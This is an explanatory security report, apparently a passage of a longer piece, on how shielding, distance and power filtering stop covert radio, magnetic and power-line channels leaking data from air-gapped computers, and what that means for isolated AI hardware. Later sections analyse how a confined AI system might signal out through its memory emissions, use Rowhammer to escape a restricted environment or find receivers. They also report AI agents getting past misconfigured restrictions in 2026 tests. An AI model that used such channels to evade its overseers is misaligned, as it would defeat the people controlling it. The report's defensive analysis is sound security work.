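Here E₁ is the field strength at a point without the enclosure, E₂ is the strength at the same point with it, and the result is in decibels. A 20-decibel enclosure reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and a 100-decibel enclosure reduces it to a hundred-thousandth of its strength and one ten-billionth of its power.

When a radio wave hits a metal wall, it drives currents in the surface, and these currents send most of the wave back. For copper at 1 gigahertz, this reflection alone is worth about 78 decibels. The part that enters the metal turns into heat as it travels. It falls to 37% of its strength over a distance called the skin depth:

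δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

ρ is the metal's resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the metal's permeability, which describes how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. Copper has a skin depth of about 2 micrometres at 1 gigahertz and 6.6 millimetres at 100 hertz. Each skin depth of metal absorbs another 8.7 decibels. A copper sheet 1 millimetre thick is almost 500 skin depths at 1 gigahertz, so practically nothing gets through the metal itself. At 100 hertz it is only 0.15 skin depths, which absorbs 1.3 decibels.

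A closed box does better at low frequencies than this suggests. The changing magnetic field drives currents around the whole box, and these produce an opposing field. For a hollow sphere of non-magnetic metal thinner than the skin depth,

SE = 10 log₁₀[1 + (2π f μ a d / 3ρ)²]

where a is the sphere's radius and d the thickness of its wall. A larger enclosure therefore blocks slow fields better than a small one with the same walls.

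| Frequency | Skin depth in copper | 1 mm copper shell, 20 cm radius | 1 mm copper shell, 1 m radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 15 mm | 1 dB | 10 dB |
| 100 Hz | 6.6 mm | 10 dB | 24 dB |
| 1 kHz | 2.1 mm | 30 dB | 44 dB |
| 315 kHz (memory regulator) | 0.12 mm | Over 100 dB | Over 100 dB |
| 1 GHz | 0.002 mm | Over 100 dB | Over 100 dB |

These figures are for a perfect shell. Real enclosures have seams, which interrupt the currents.

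### Where a cage leaks

At radio frequencies, the openings in a cage matter far more than the thickness of its walls. A long, narrow gap works like an antenna, and its length matters more than its width. As a rule of thumb, a gap of length L limits the shielding to about 20 log₁₀(λ/2L) decibels, where λ is the wavelength. A cage with a 12.5-centimetre gap provides no shielding against a 1,200-megahertz memory clock. A 1-centimetre gap limits the shielding to about 22 decibels for that clock and about 94 decibels for a regulator's signal at 315 kilohertz.

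Builders line the door of a shielded room with springy metal fingers that touch the frame all the way around. They bring in air through metal honeycomb, whose cells are narrow tubes that block waves too long to fit inside them. A tube 3 millimetres wide and 12 millimetres deep weakens a 10-gigahertz signal by more than 100 decibels. A wire through the wall leaks more than a hole of the same size, because it picks up signals inside the room and radiates them outside.

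A room that achieves 100 decibels of shielding would in practice stop the memory channels described earlier. In the RAMBO tests, the signal was 38 decibels above the noise at 50 centimetres, and data sent at 100 bits a second arrived without errors when the signal was only 8 decibels above the noise. Behind that shielding, the signal at 50 centimetres would be 62 decibels below the noise. To make up the 70-decibel difference by sending more slowly, the program would need about 28 hours for each bit, or 13 years for a 4,096-bit key. But if leaks in the room reduced the shielding to 20 decibels, the signal at 50 centimetres would be about as good as it was at 4 metres with no shielding.

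### Magnetic signals through a cage

In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used magnetic fields that change fewer than 50 times a second. Their program makes the processor alternate between working and idling, which varies the current in the cables from the power supply. With a laboratory magnetic sensor 1 metre away, they received 1 bit a second. The error rate was 0% for a server, 10% for a desktop and 20% for a very small PC. At 40 bits a second, the signal was reliable only within a few centimetres.

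The evidence that ODINI works through a cage is weaker. The researchers calculated that closed metal cubes with walls 0.5 to 3 millimetres thick weaken such slowly changing fields by at most 5 decibels. They also put the desktop in a Faraday cage, a conducting metal enclosure, and detected its signal 1 metre away at 4.8 decibels above the noise, about as strong as in their other measurements at that distance. But the signal changed only 4.7 times a second, slow enough to pass through almost any cage, and they report no data rate or error rate for this test. A large copper room would also weaken such fields by more than the 5 decibels they calculated for the cubes.

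In *MAGNETO* (2018), Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici received similar signals with an ordinary smartphone's compass sensor. The phone had to be within 12 centimetres of the computer and received between 0.2 and 5 bits a second, so a 4,096-bit key would take between 14 minutes and almost 6 hours. The sensor stays on in airplane mode because it does not count as a communication device, and magnetic fields that change this slowly can reach it through a shielding case. The attacker would still have to infect both the computer and the phone. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of ways to leak data from isolated computers, lists other magnetic channels that use hard disks and the images on a screen.

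#### MagWhisper

In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) achieved a much higher rate with a GPU. Their program, MagWhisper, makes the GPU alternate between arithmetic and memory reads, so the current in its power cables varies several hundred times a second. The program sends data by changing that frequency, and a magnetic sensor costing about $3 receives the signal.

At rates above 130 bits a second, MagWhisper's error rates were 1.2% for a GTX 1080 Ti, 1.3% for an RTX 3060 Ti and 3.0% for an RTX 2070. The paper's summary gives only the best card's result, over 133 bits a second with fewer than 1.2% errors. Most tests used a distance of 10 centimetres. At 35 centimetres, the longest distance tested, 5.5% of the bits were wrong. ODINI reached 1 metre, at 1 bit a second and with a sensor that cost about 550 times as much, although Xiao and colleagues say that MagWhisper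 has a longer range.

MagWhisper also worked with the computer inside a Faraday cage and the sensor in a nearby drawer. At 72 bits a second, 0.9% of the bits were wrong. Error correction lowered this to less than 0.1% but cut the useful rate to 41 bits a second. The paper does not give the distance to the sensor or the cage's material or thickness. The cage's details matter because MagWhisper's signal changes much faster than ODINI's. According to the formula for a closed shell, a solid copper box would weaken a 1-kilohertz field by about 30 decibels, while thin foil or wire mesh would weaken it much less. The signal passed through the cage in this test, but shielding may still weaken it.

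The same program also varies the radio emission from the GPU's memory. With a software radio and a directional antenna, Xiao and colleagues received 133 bits a second from up to 14 metres away, with an error rate below 0.7%. This signal was at about 5.5 gigahertz, and they acknowledge in their conference slides that shielding can block it. So MagWhisper can pass through a cage, but it can't then reach across a large room.

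#### Why the magnetic range is so short

Like MagTracer, the paper explains the magnetic signal with the formula for one long, straight wire. For a current of 30 amperes, this gives 17 microteslas at 35 centimetres. The sensor can detect changes of about a thousandth of a microtesla, so by this formula it should detect the GPU's current from 6 kilometres away. But the field in the paper's recordings varies by only about 0.3 microteslas.

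The formula leaves out the return current, which flows back through a neighbouring wire and cancels most of the field. For two parallel wires a small distance s apart, the field is at most

B = μ₀ I s / (2π r²)

If the wires are 5 millimetres apart, a current of 30 amperes produces a magnetic field of 3 microteslas at 10 centimetres and 0.24 at 35. Only the changing part of the current carries data. If that is a tenth of the total, the signal is about 0.3 microteslas at 10 centimetres, which fits the recordings, and 0.024 at 35. The background near the computer fluctuated by as much as 4 microteslas, so errors should increase with distance, as they did. Even without background fluctuations, the signal would fall to the limit of the sensor's resolution at about 1.7 metres.

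A better sensor or a slower signal would extend the range somewhat, but each doubling of the distance cuts the field to a quarter or less. Magnetic channels are therefore a danger mainly where someone can leave a phone or a hidden sensor next to the cage. Keeping the computers a few metres from the walls of a shielded room removes most of the risk.

### What leaves by wire

The power cable into a shielded room can carry signals out in two ways. High-frequency currents from the circuit boards travel along it, and the current it supplies rises and falls with the computers' workload.

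Filters made of coils and capacitors, fitted where the power cable enters a shielded room, let the 50- or 60-hertz supply through and divert higher-frequency currents into the metal wall. US specifications for these rooms require the filters to weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by at least 100 decibels.

The workload is harder to hide. In *PowerHammer* (2018), Guri and colleagues sent data through the power lines by changing a processor's workload, and received it by measuring the current at either the computer's own cable or the building's electrical panel. *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of stealing cryptocurrency keys, gives the rate at the panel as 10 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 26 seconds to send and a 4,096-bit key about 7 minutes. Measuring at the panel requires access to it, so a locked electrical room inside the guarded area is a simple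 defence.

A filter can block changes in current that occur thousands of times a second. But if a program changes the workload only a few times a second, the signal stays within a few hertz of the supply frequency, and the filter lets it through. To hide these slow changes, the owner has to keep the power drawn from outside constant, either by running extra work when the computers are idle or by storing energy. Smoothing a 500-watt change that lasts a tenth of a second takes only 50 joules, which capacitors can supply. Smoothing one that lasts ten minutes takes 83 watt-hours, about as much as a large laptop battery holds.

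Optical fibre is a better solution for data cables. It carries light through glass, so it does not pick up stray electrical signals inside the room and conduct them outside. The fibre can enter through a narrow metal tube that blocks radio waves in the same way as the openings in a honeycomb vent. The cable must not contain metal, which some manufacturers add for strength. Fibre does not stop anyone from sending data over the network connection itself, so it cannot replace an air gap.

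### Emission zones

Official rules combine shielding with distance. *TEMPEST standards and guides* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024) divides the rules into equipment tests, building measurements and installation instructions.

NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. Level A, the strictest, assumes an attacker 1 metre away or in the next room, according to the trade website Test & Measurement Tips. Level C assumes that the signal reaching the attacker has weakened as much as it would over 100 metres of open space, according to Interelectronix's *shielding standards*. Level B is in between. In the far field, a signal weakens by 40 decibels between 1 and 100 metres, so Level C equipment can emit much more than Level A equipment.

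Germany publishes its own version of this system. In BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*, the country's information security agency sets the minimum standard for each distance:

| Distance | Equipment for data up to SECRET | Equipment for data up to CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Over 8 to 20 m | Level A | Zone 1 |
| Over 20 to 100 m | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| Over 100 to 1,000 m | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
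| Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |

Many ordinary commercial devices already meet the Zone 3 limits. Level A devices must emit very little both through the air and along their cables, which makes them noticeably more expensive. Every device must pass an emission test before it handles classified data.

Walls can weaken signals as distance does. NATO has a procedure for measuring how much a building weakens them, and inspectors use the results to assign each room to a zone. A room with thick walls may therefore qualify for less expensive equipment than its distance from the fence alone would allow.

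Zones protect best against accidental emissions, because malicious software may produce a stronger or more recognisable signal than the equipment gives off in normal use. The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026) describes a program that changes a screen's pixels so that the video cable sends out data. Researchers at Shandong University received the data from up to 208 metres away. A 100-metre zone around the equipment would not have been enough, although this signal came from a video cable rather than from memory.

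### Separating red from black

Installation rules also separate "red" equipment, which handles unencrypted secrets, from "black" equipment, which handles only encrypted or non-secret data. Each side has its own networks, hardware and cables, with minimum distances between them. Without these distances, a signal from a red cable could spread to an unconnected black cable, which could carry the secret out of the guarded area.

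Guri recommends this separation as a defence against RAMBO, and also recommends keeping radio receivers at least several metres from air-gapped computers. The separation requires an organisation to buy some equipment twice and leave room between the two sets.

### Building and testing a shielded room

US intelligence agencies handle secrets in rooms called SCIFs, which follow a directive, ICD 705. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that a SCIF often relies on its distance from the edge of the site and does not block radio signals by itself. To block them, it must meet a separate National Security Agency specification, NSA 94-106, which requires 100 decibels of shielding at 10 gigahertz. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* says this takes metal on all six sides, a special door, electrical filters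 and protection for every pipe and cable that passes through.

According to Adamo Security, a company that works on secure rooms, the US Navy decided in July 2023 to require radio shielding in all its new SCIFs, and in existing ones when they are renovated.

To test a room's shielding, engineers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, then compare the received signal with one measured at the same distance without the wall. The NSA's method puts the transmitter inside, as in a real leak, while the IEEE standard puts it outside. The engineers repeat the test at several frequencies and check around doors, filters and air ducts. To find small leaks, they can also send a current of about 100 kilohertz through the metal shell and move a small probe along the seams. Some guidance recommends another check after the floors and wall coverings are installed, because the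 installation may have damaged the shield.

These tests may miss low-frequency magnetic fields. The method published by IEEE (2007) normally covers 9 kilohertz to 18 gigahertz, although testers can extend it down to 50 hertz. MagWhisper's signal is below 9 kilohertz, and ODINI's is below 50 hertz. The specification for one US shielded room requires 100 decibels of magnetic shielding at 1 megahertz but only 55 at 10 kilohertz.

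If this room's shielding weakens at low frequencies as a thin metal shell's does, it would provide about 35 decibels at 1 kilohertz and 1 decibel at 10 hertz. At 35 decibels, MagWhisper's range would shrink from 35 centimetres to about 5, while ODINI's slowest signals would be almost unaffected. An owner worried about such signals can use mu-metal, an alloy that draws magnetic fields into itself and away from the space outside. Guri and colleagues note that very low frequencies are hard to block even with mu-metal. Magnetically shielded rooms need several layers of such metal, weigh several tons and are expensive.

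### What the other defences cost

An organisation that cannot shield a room has several other options:

| Defence | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Keeping outsiders at a distance | Takes a lot of space |
| Banning phones and other receivers | Relies on people following the rule, and does not affect receivers outside the area |
| Transmitting radio noise | Disrupts other radio equipment and uses power |
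| Generating or cancelling magnetic fields | Needs expensive equipment |
| Running random work on the computer | Slows other programs, and malware may stop it |
| Monitoring memory activity | Causes many false alarms and slows the computer |
| Monitoring radio or magnetic signals | Needs extra equipment and causes false alarms |

Distance reliably weakens a signal, but the land required grows quickly. A zone with a radius of 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres. Extending the radius to 100 metres multiplies the area by 25 but weakens the signal by only another 14 decibels in the far field. To match a wall that weakens the signal by 100 decibels, an organisation relying on distance alone would have to move the nearest possible receiver from 1 metre away to 100 kilometres away.

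Banning receivers costs much less, but the ban has to cover the devices themselves, because MAGNETO shows that airplane mode and shielding cases are not enough. Searches at the door would also help keep out small sensors that someone could hide in furniture, like the one used with MagWhisper.

Masking noise works only if it covers the frequencies that carry the signal. For radio signals from memory, that means the clock frequencies of every type of memory in the room. Guri warns that the noise transmitters contain radio hardware and antennas, which can create another security risk inside the protected area. To mask slow magnetic signals, commercial generators can produce fields hundreds of times stronger than the processor's. The masking field has to vary unpredictably, because a receiver could easily filter out a regular one. An eavesdropper can still average out random noise over time,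 so raising the noise by 20 decibels makes a weak signal take about 100 times as long to receive but does not block it completely.

Random memory accesses produce noise at the right frequencies without a transmitter. But they compete with useful work for the memory, and malware with enough control over the computer can turn them off.

Security software may detect the program that sends the data by looking for unusual patterns of memory access, either from the operating system or from the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Monitoring from the hypervisor is harder for malware to disable because the malware runs inside a virtual machine. But hundreds of ordinary processes use memory all the time, and Guri found that every monitoring method he tried produced many false alarms, although he gives no rates. ODINI is also hard to detect this way because its program consists of ordinary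 calculations and pauses.

An external radio monitor does not slow the computer, and malware on the computer cannot switch it off. However, the memory clock emits a signal whether or not anyone is using it to send data, so the monitor must distinguish a hidden message from normal variation in that signal.

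## What this means for isolated AI hardware

The owner of an AI system may isolate its hardware to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, to keep the data it processes secret, or to stop the system itself from acting on the outside world. The weights of a leading model can fill more than a terabyte, whereas a password, an encryption key or a short message takes up less than a kilobyte. This difference largely determines what an attacker could achieve through a physical channel.

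### How long a leak would take

The time needed to send a file is

t = 8n / R

where t is the time in seconds, n is the size of the file in bytes and R is the rate in bits per second. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, puts the storage needed for the weights of leading models in the terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits a second, which memory signals have reached at 6 metres, sending it would take about 250 years. At 300,000 bits a second, BitJabber's fastest rate, it would take about 10 months, with an antenna close to the machine the whole time.

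| Data | Size | At 10 bits a second | At 1,000 bits a second | At 300,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 4,096 bits | 7 minutes | 4 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Ten pages of text | 20 kilobytes | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| Small set of weights added to a public model | 10 megabytes | 3 months | 22 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weights of a leading model | 1 terabyte | 25,000 years | 250 years | 10 months |

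These times are for a program that transmits continuously and without errors. A thief could shorten them by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with only a small loss of quality. If 100 machines could each send 1,000 bits a second on separate frequencies, they would send the smaller file in under eight months. But memory of the same type runs at nearly the same clock frequency, so the signals would probably overlap.

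*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, includes a similar calculation for a smaller model. At 5,000 bits a second, sending a model with 70 billion one-byte weights out of the building would take over three years.

Stealing a whole model would be much easier for an attacker who could hide equipment in the data centre. The fastest example in the MIRI survey is an experiment that sent 17 million bits a second as sound through 6 centimetres of steel. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take just over five days. The experiment used clean, flat metal and a gel to help the sound pass into it, so a device hidden in a real rack would probably be slower. An attacker who can install such a device might also be able to steal a storage drive, which would be quicker.

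### Keys, conversations and designs

A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the data it protects. An attacker might already have copied an encrypted backup of the weights or intercepted an encrypted drive between data centres. A signal lasting a few seconds could then carry the key out and give the attacker the whole model. Owners can reduce this risk by keeping keys in separate hardware, because a malicious program cannot send a key that it cannot read. Frequent key changes help less, because a new key does not protect copies encrypted with the old one.

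Conversations are also small enough to leak. At 1,000 bits a second, a program could send about 125 characters of plain text a second, or roughly 20 words, which is enough to copy one user's conversation as it happens. But a GPU that serves many users may produce thousands of tokens a second. Each token takes about 17 bits if the model has a vocabulary as large as Llama's, so the channel could carry fewer than 60 tokens a second, and the program would have to choose which conversations to send.

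Training data is at least as hard to steal in bulk as the weights. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was trained on more than 10 terabytes of data. At 1,000 bits a second, sending that much data would take over 2,500 years.

An eavesdropper who has no program on the machine learns much less about its data. *Kraken* could only count tokens from a metre away. Recovering individual words required a probe at the circuit board, which an outsider could not place in a guarded data centre without help.

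A model's design is more exposed, because an eavesdropper with ModelSpy's equipment can reconstruct much of it from a few metres away. Even without such eavesdropping, RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can remember it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends this concern to the methods that companies use to improve their models. It lists 44 ways to steal such methods and notes that a thief could learn some of the methods from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Ten pages about a new training method would take about three minutes to send by radio, but an attacker would not need radio if an employee disclosed the method in conversation.

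### Could an AI system signal through its own hardware?

Some writers on AI risk worry that the AI system itself might be the attacker. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) suggested that people trying to confine an AI system much more intelligent than they are should disconnect it from networks and also surround it with metal mesh, because it might otherwise produce radio signals that affect nearby receivers.

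Bostrom also described an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. They used a search program to find a circuit that would oscillate steadily. The program connected transistors on a circuit board in many ways, tested each arrangement, and varied the best ones to produce new candidates. One successful circuit was a radio receiver rather than an oscillator. It used the tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program had no instructions about radio and kept the circuit because its output scored well.

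Members of an online forum about AI risk drew a similar lesson from System Bus Radio, whose tune Entriken had picked up to 2 metres from his computer. One pointed out that a human had invented the trick and a far more intelligent machine might find better ones. Another noted that magnetic signals can pass through a Faraday cage, and suggested that important military computers need massive iron shielding unless they are at least 100 feet from other devices. That distance is far greater than the measurements support, since the ODINI signal reached about a metre at 1 bit a second.

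An unusually clever attacker could gain more if defenders have missed a channel, and Lampson thought it unlikely that defenders would know every channel in a complex system. The MIRI survey argues that the number of physical channels is finite and that a defence can cover all of them, but it calls this a strong claim and invites people to find gaps in its list. The list includes radio and light, sound in air, metal and cooling water, and electrical signals in power cables and in the water itself. Shannon's limit caps the data rate of each channel however the attacker encodes the signal, so a defender who weakens the signal enough does not have to predict the encoding.

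The evolved radio is good evidence that a search can exploit physical effects its designers overlooked, but weaker evidence that an AI system could send a message this way, because the search program could measure the result of every attempt and improve on it. An AI system transmitting through its memory could not measure the strength of its signal outside the building, and would have to rely on published research and its own calculations.

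#### What the AI system would control

When a language model can only write text, the software that runs it decides when the GPU reads its memory. The model can still influence the length of its replies, which an observer may be able to detect from the emissions, but this would carry at most a few bits per reply. An AI agent that can write and run its own programs has much more control and could use the same methods as human attackers. Most of these methods need no administrator rights.

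An AI system still could not send itself out this way, because transmitting its weights would take 250 years, just as it would for a thief. It could send a password, a key or a request for help, so it matters who receives the message.

#### Who would be listening

In all the experiments with deliberate signals, the researchers controlled the receiver and knew what to look for. An AI system would need an accomplice with a receiver, or would have to take over a nearby device, which usually requires the connection it lacks. It might instead imitate a standard radio format that some device already listens for. Camurati and Francillon imitated several such formats using only memory accesses. However, a receiver has to be in range and expecting that kind of message, and many devices reject messages that aren't encrypted with the right key.

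Bostrom thought a highly intelligent AI system might persuade one of its keepers to help it. But unless guards searched everyone who left, a willing keeper could simply carry a drive out.

Communication through memory emissions is also one-way. A program can make memory emit radio waves but cannot normally use it to receive them, so the AI system would not know whether its message had arrived. An accomplice might reply by changing something the computer's sensors can measure, such as temperature. In *BitWhisper* (2015), Guri and colleagues sent data between neighbouring computers by heating one and reading the temperature sensors of the other. This worked in both directions, but at no more than 8 bits an hour, so a five-letter reply at 8 bits per letter would take at least five hours.

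#### Competing with other machines

A data centre contains thousands of other machines that emit similar signals. Suppose the signals from 1,000 of them are each as strong at the receiver as the message, and together act like random noise. The message would then be 30 decibels below the noise. In the RAMBO tests, 100 bits a second arrived without errors when the signal was 8 decibels above the noise. To make up the 38-decibel difference, the program would have to send about 6,300 times more slowly, or roughly one bit a minute, so a 4,096-bit key would take three days to send.

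Interference from other machines would therefore slow the leak considerably but might not stop it. Nobody has measured this in a working data centre, where interference may be stronger or less random. An AI system that controlled many of the machines could also strengthen its signal by making their memory traffic rise and fall together.

A well-built shielded room would hinder the sender far more than this interference does.

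#### Escaping with bit flips

Rowhammer could help an AI system escape from a restricted part of a computer. In another forum discussion, a sceptic argued that such attacks rarely matter outside the laboratory, because the attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, find a useful bit to flip, run code without interruption for minutes or days, and avoid crashing the machine. The sceptic added that critical systems can run the same calculation on three computers and accept the majority result, so an error in one has no effect.

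The GPUThor results support part of this argument. With ECC on, the attack took days to prepare and caused repeated crashes that should alert an attentive operator. But an AI agent that is allowed to run code on a GPU does not have to break in first, and it may be able to identify the hardware it runs on. Few owners of AI hardware are likely to run everything on three machines, because that would triple the cost.

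An AI system that took over its host computer would still be behind the air gap. It might be able to switch off monitoring software, or read a key and send it out by radio. It could not easily disable a control that runs on separate hardware, such as a device that limits the traffic on a network cable.

### What attackers have actually used

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known malware toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and ESET found no actual or suspected case of covert physical transmission. Its definition of air-gap malware included any hidden offline channel, so it would have counted a toolkit that used radio.

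The toolkits were built for espionage and attacked only Windows computers. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or a feature that automatically ran programs from USB drives. About half could only send data out of the isolated network, so the attackers could not send the malware new instructions. Some of the attacks seem to have depended on someone inside the target organisation handling the drives.

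This record may be incomplete, because security companies usually find malware through reports from their customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send any. Several toolkits operated for years before anyone exposed them. ESET mentions alleged sightings of more exotic channels, but no case that other experts had reviewed and published. However, analysts had samples of most of the known toolkits and would probably have seen any code for sending data by radio. ESET advises defenders to first block the methods that real malware has used, and only then spend money on blocking others.

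TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a similar later case, in which a group called GoldenJackal stole information from isolated government systems in Europe at least three times, again using USB drives.

No confirmed use of Rowhammer by criminals or spies appears to be public. The bit-flip attacks described earlier were all researchers' demonstrations. Real attacks could be easy to miss, because an operator may blame a crash or a corrupted file on faulty memory and replace the chip without looking further. The risk may also rise once the GPUThor code is public.

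In the AI containment failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, AI agents got past incomplete or misconfigured restrictions during tests and training, according to Anadolu Agency (2026) and the Press Trust of India (2026). The reported routes were ordinary network connections, not physical channels.

### What security guidance asks for

The most influential guidance on protecting model weights is RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 methods of attack, including side channels and access to air-gapped networks. Side channels were one of the two methods the experts disagreed about most. The report defines five security levels based on which attackers the owner wants to stop. An independent group, the SL5 Task Force, has since drafted a detailed standard for the highest level.

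| Level | Attackers | Measures relevant to physical channels |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary security of a cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guards and restricted access for visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Regular searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, hardware limits on output, and no other devices near the weights |
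| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Shielded rooms and racks, and protected power supplies, in the task force's draft |

Emission control therefore begins only at the fourth level. This seems reasonable given the record of real-world attacks, since criminals have easier ways to steal data. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a follow-up by Nevo, who led the RAND report, still lists both air-gap access and leaked emissions as threats.

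#### The draft for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's draft. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and developing new chips, so that AI companies could reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

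The draft requires all computers with access to the protected models to be in rooms with radio shielding and equipment that prevents outsiders from analysing the power supply. It forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones. The systems that hold the weights also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, the specification used for some secure government rooms. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need the specification's full 100 decibels of shielding, or how to separate the power and cooling of different secure areas.

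A further safeguard is a hardware limit on outgoing data. The systems with access to the weights form a separate enclave, and a device at its boundary restricts how much data can leave each second. Copying the whole model should then take too long to be worthwhile, even if the attacker goes unnoticed. The draft does not specify a limit, but at about 25,000 bits a second, a terabyte would take ten years to copy, and the systems could still send around 500 words of plain text a second.

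A physical channel bypasses this limit because its signal does not pass through the network cable. A hidden radio signal of 1,000 bits a second would add only 4% to the permitted flow, which would barely speed up the theft of the weights. BitJabber's 300,000 bits a second would be twelve times the limit. Shielding the machines, or at least keeping receivers away from them, is therefore necessary for the limit to work. Neither measure prevents the theft of a key, which is small enough to send within the permitted flow.

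Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI system that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as a form of insider threat, but leave specific measures against it to a later version. Some of their general rules would still help. The enclave may run only tested and digitally signed code, which would make it harder for an AI agent to start a hammering or signalling program there. Experiments that AI models write run elsewhere on the isolated network, in restricted environments. An agent there could misuse the hardware more freely, but it would have less to steal because these environments have no direct access to the weights.

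#### Memory and Rowhammer

The draft's summary of requirements for AI processors covers encryption, tampering, access from the host computer and checks on the code they run. It does not require a particular type of memory or protection against Rowhammer. A rule requiring HBM would be easy to follow, since most data-centre processors already use it, but GPUThor's failure on one older HBM card is weak support for such a rule. Buyers could instead ask manufacturers for test results on the exact processor and memory they plan to use.

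Guo and Tomlinson take a broader approach in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), written for the US standards agency NIST. They published the draft in July and invited comments until late September. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft is voluntary, and the threats it covers include silent data corruption, weaknesses in AI processors and hardware shared between customers. It excludes buildings, power and cooling, which NIST plans to address in a related project.

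Ordinary data centres have little other guidance on emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls outside classified settings.

### When a small leak is acceptable

The MIRI survey addresses a different kind of isolation. It describes a scenario in which countries have agreed to limit how they use AI processors, and each country's inspectors monitor the network cables of the others' data centres. A country might cheat by hiding transmitters in its servers to send data around the monitors. Isolation here is meant to prevent secret computing, such as an undeclared training run, which normally needs far more data than a slow channel can carry.

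The author argues that inspectors could therefore accept a leak of a few thousand bits a second. By Shannon's formula, keeping a channel one gigahertz wide below 1,000 bits a second requires a signal about 62 decibels weaker than the noise. The proposed defence combines metal enclosures, which weaken the signal, with transmitters that add radio noise inside them. Sensors programmed with the noise pattern can subtract it and look for hidden signals, but a cheater who lacks the pattern cannot. The author estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers, but bases this on three weeks of research and has not built the system.

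Inspectors would also open some of the servers. If a share p of them contain hidden equipment, and an inspection always finds it, the chance of catching at least one among n randomly chosen servers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of the servers contain hidden equipment, inspecting 150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding some. A country caught even once would face the consequences of breaking the agreement. An AI system might face a similar risk if its operators would shut it down after finding a single hidden message. But a spy who steals a key may not care about being found out afterwards, because the key has already been taken out of the building by then.
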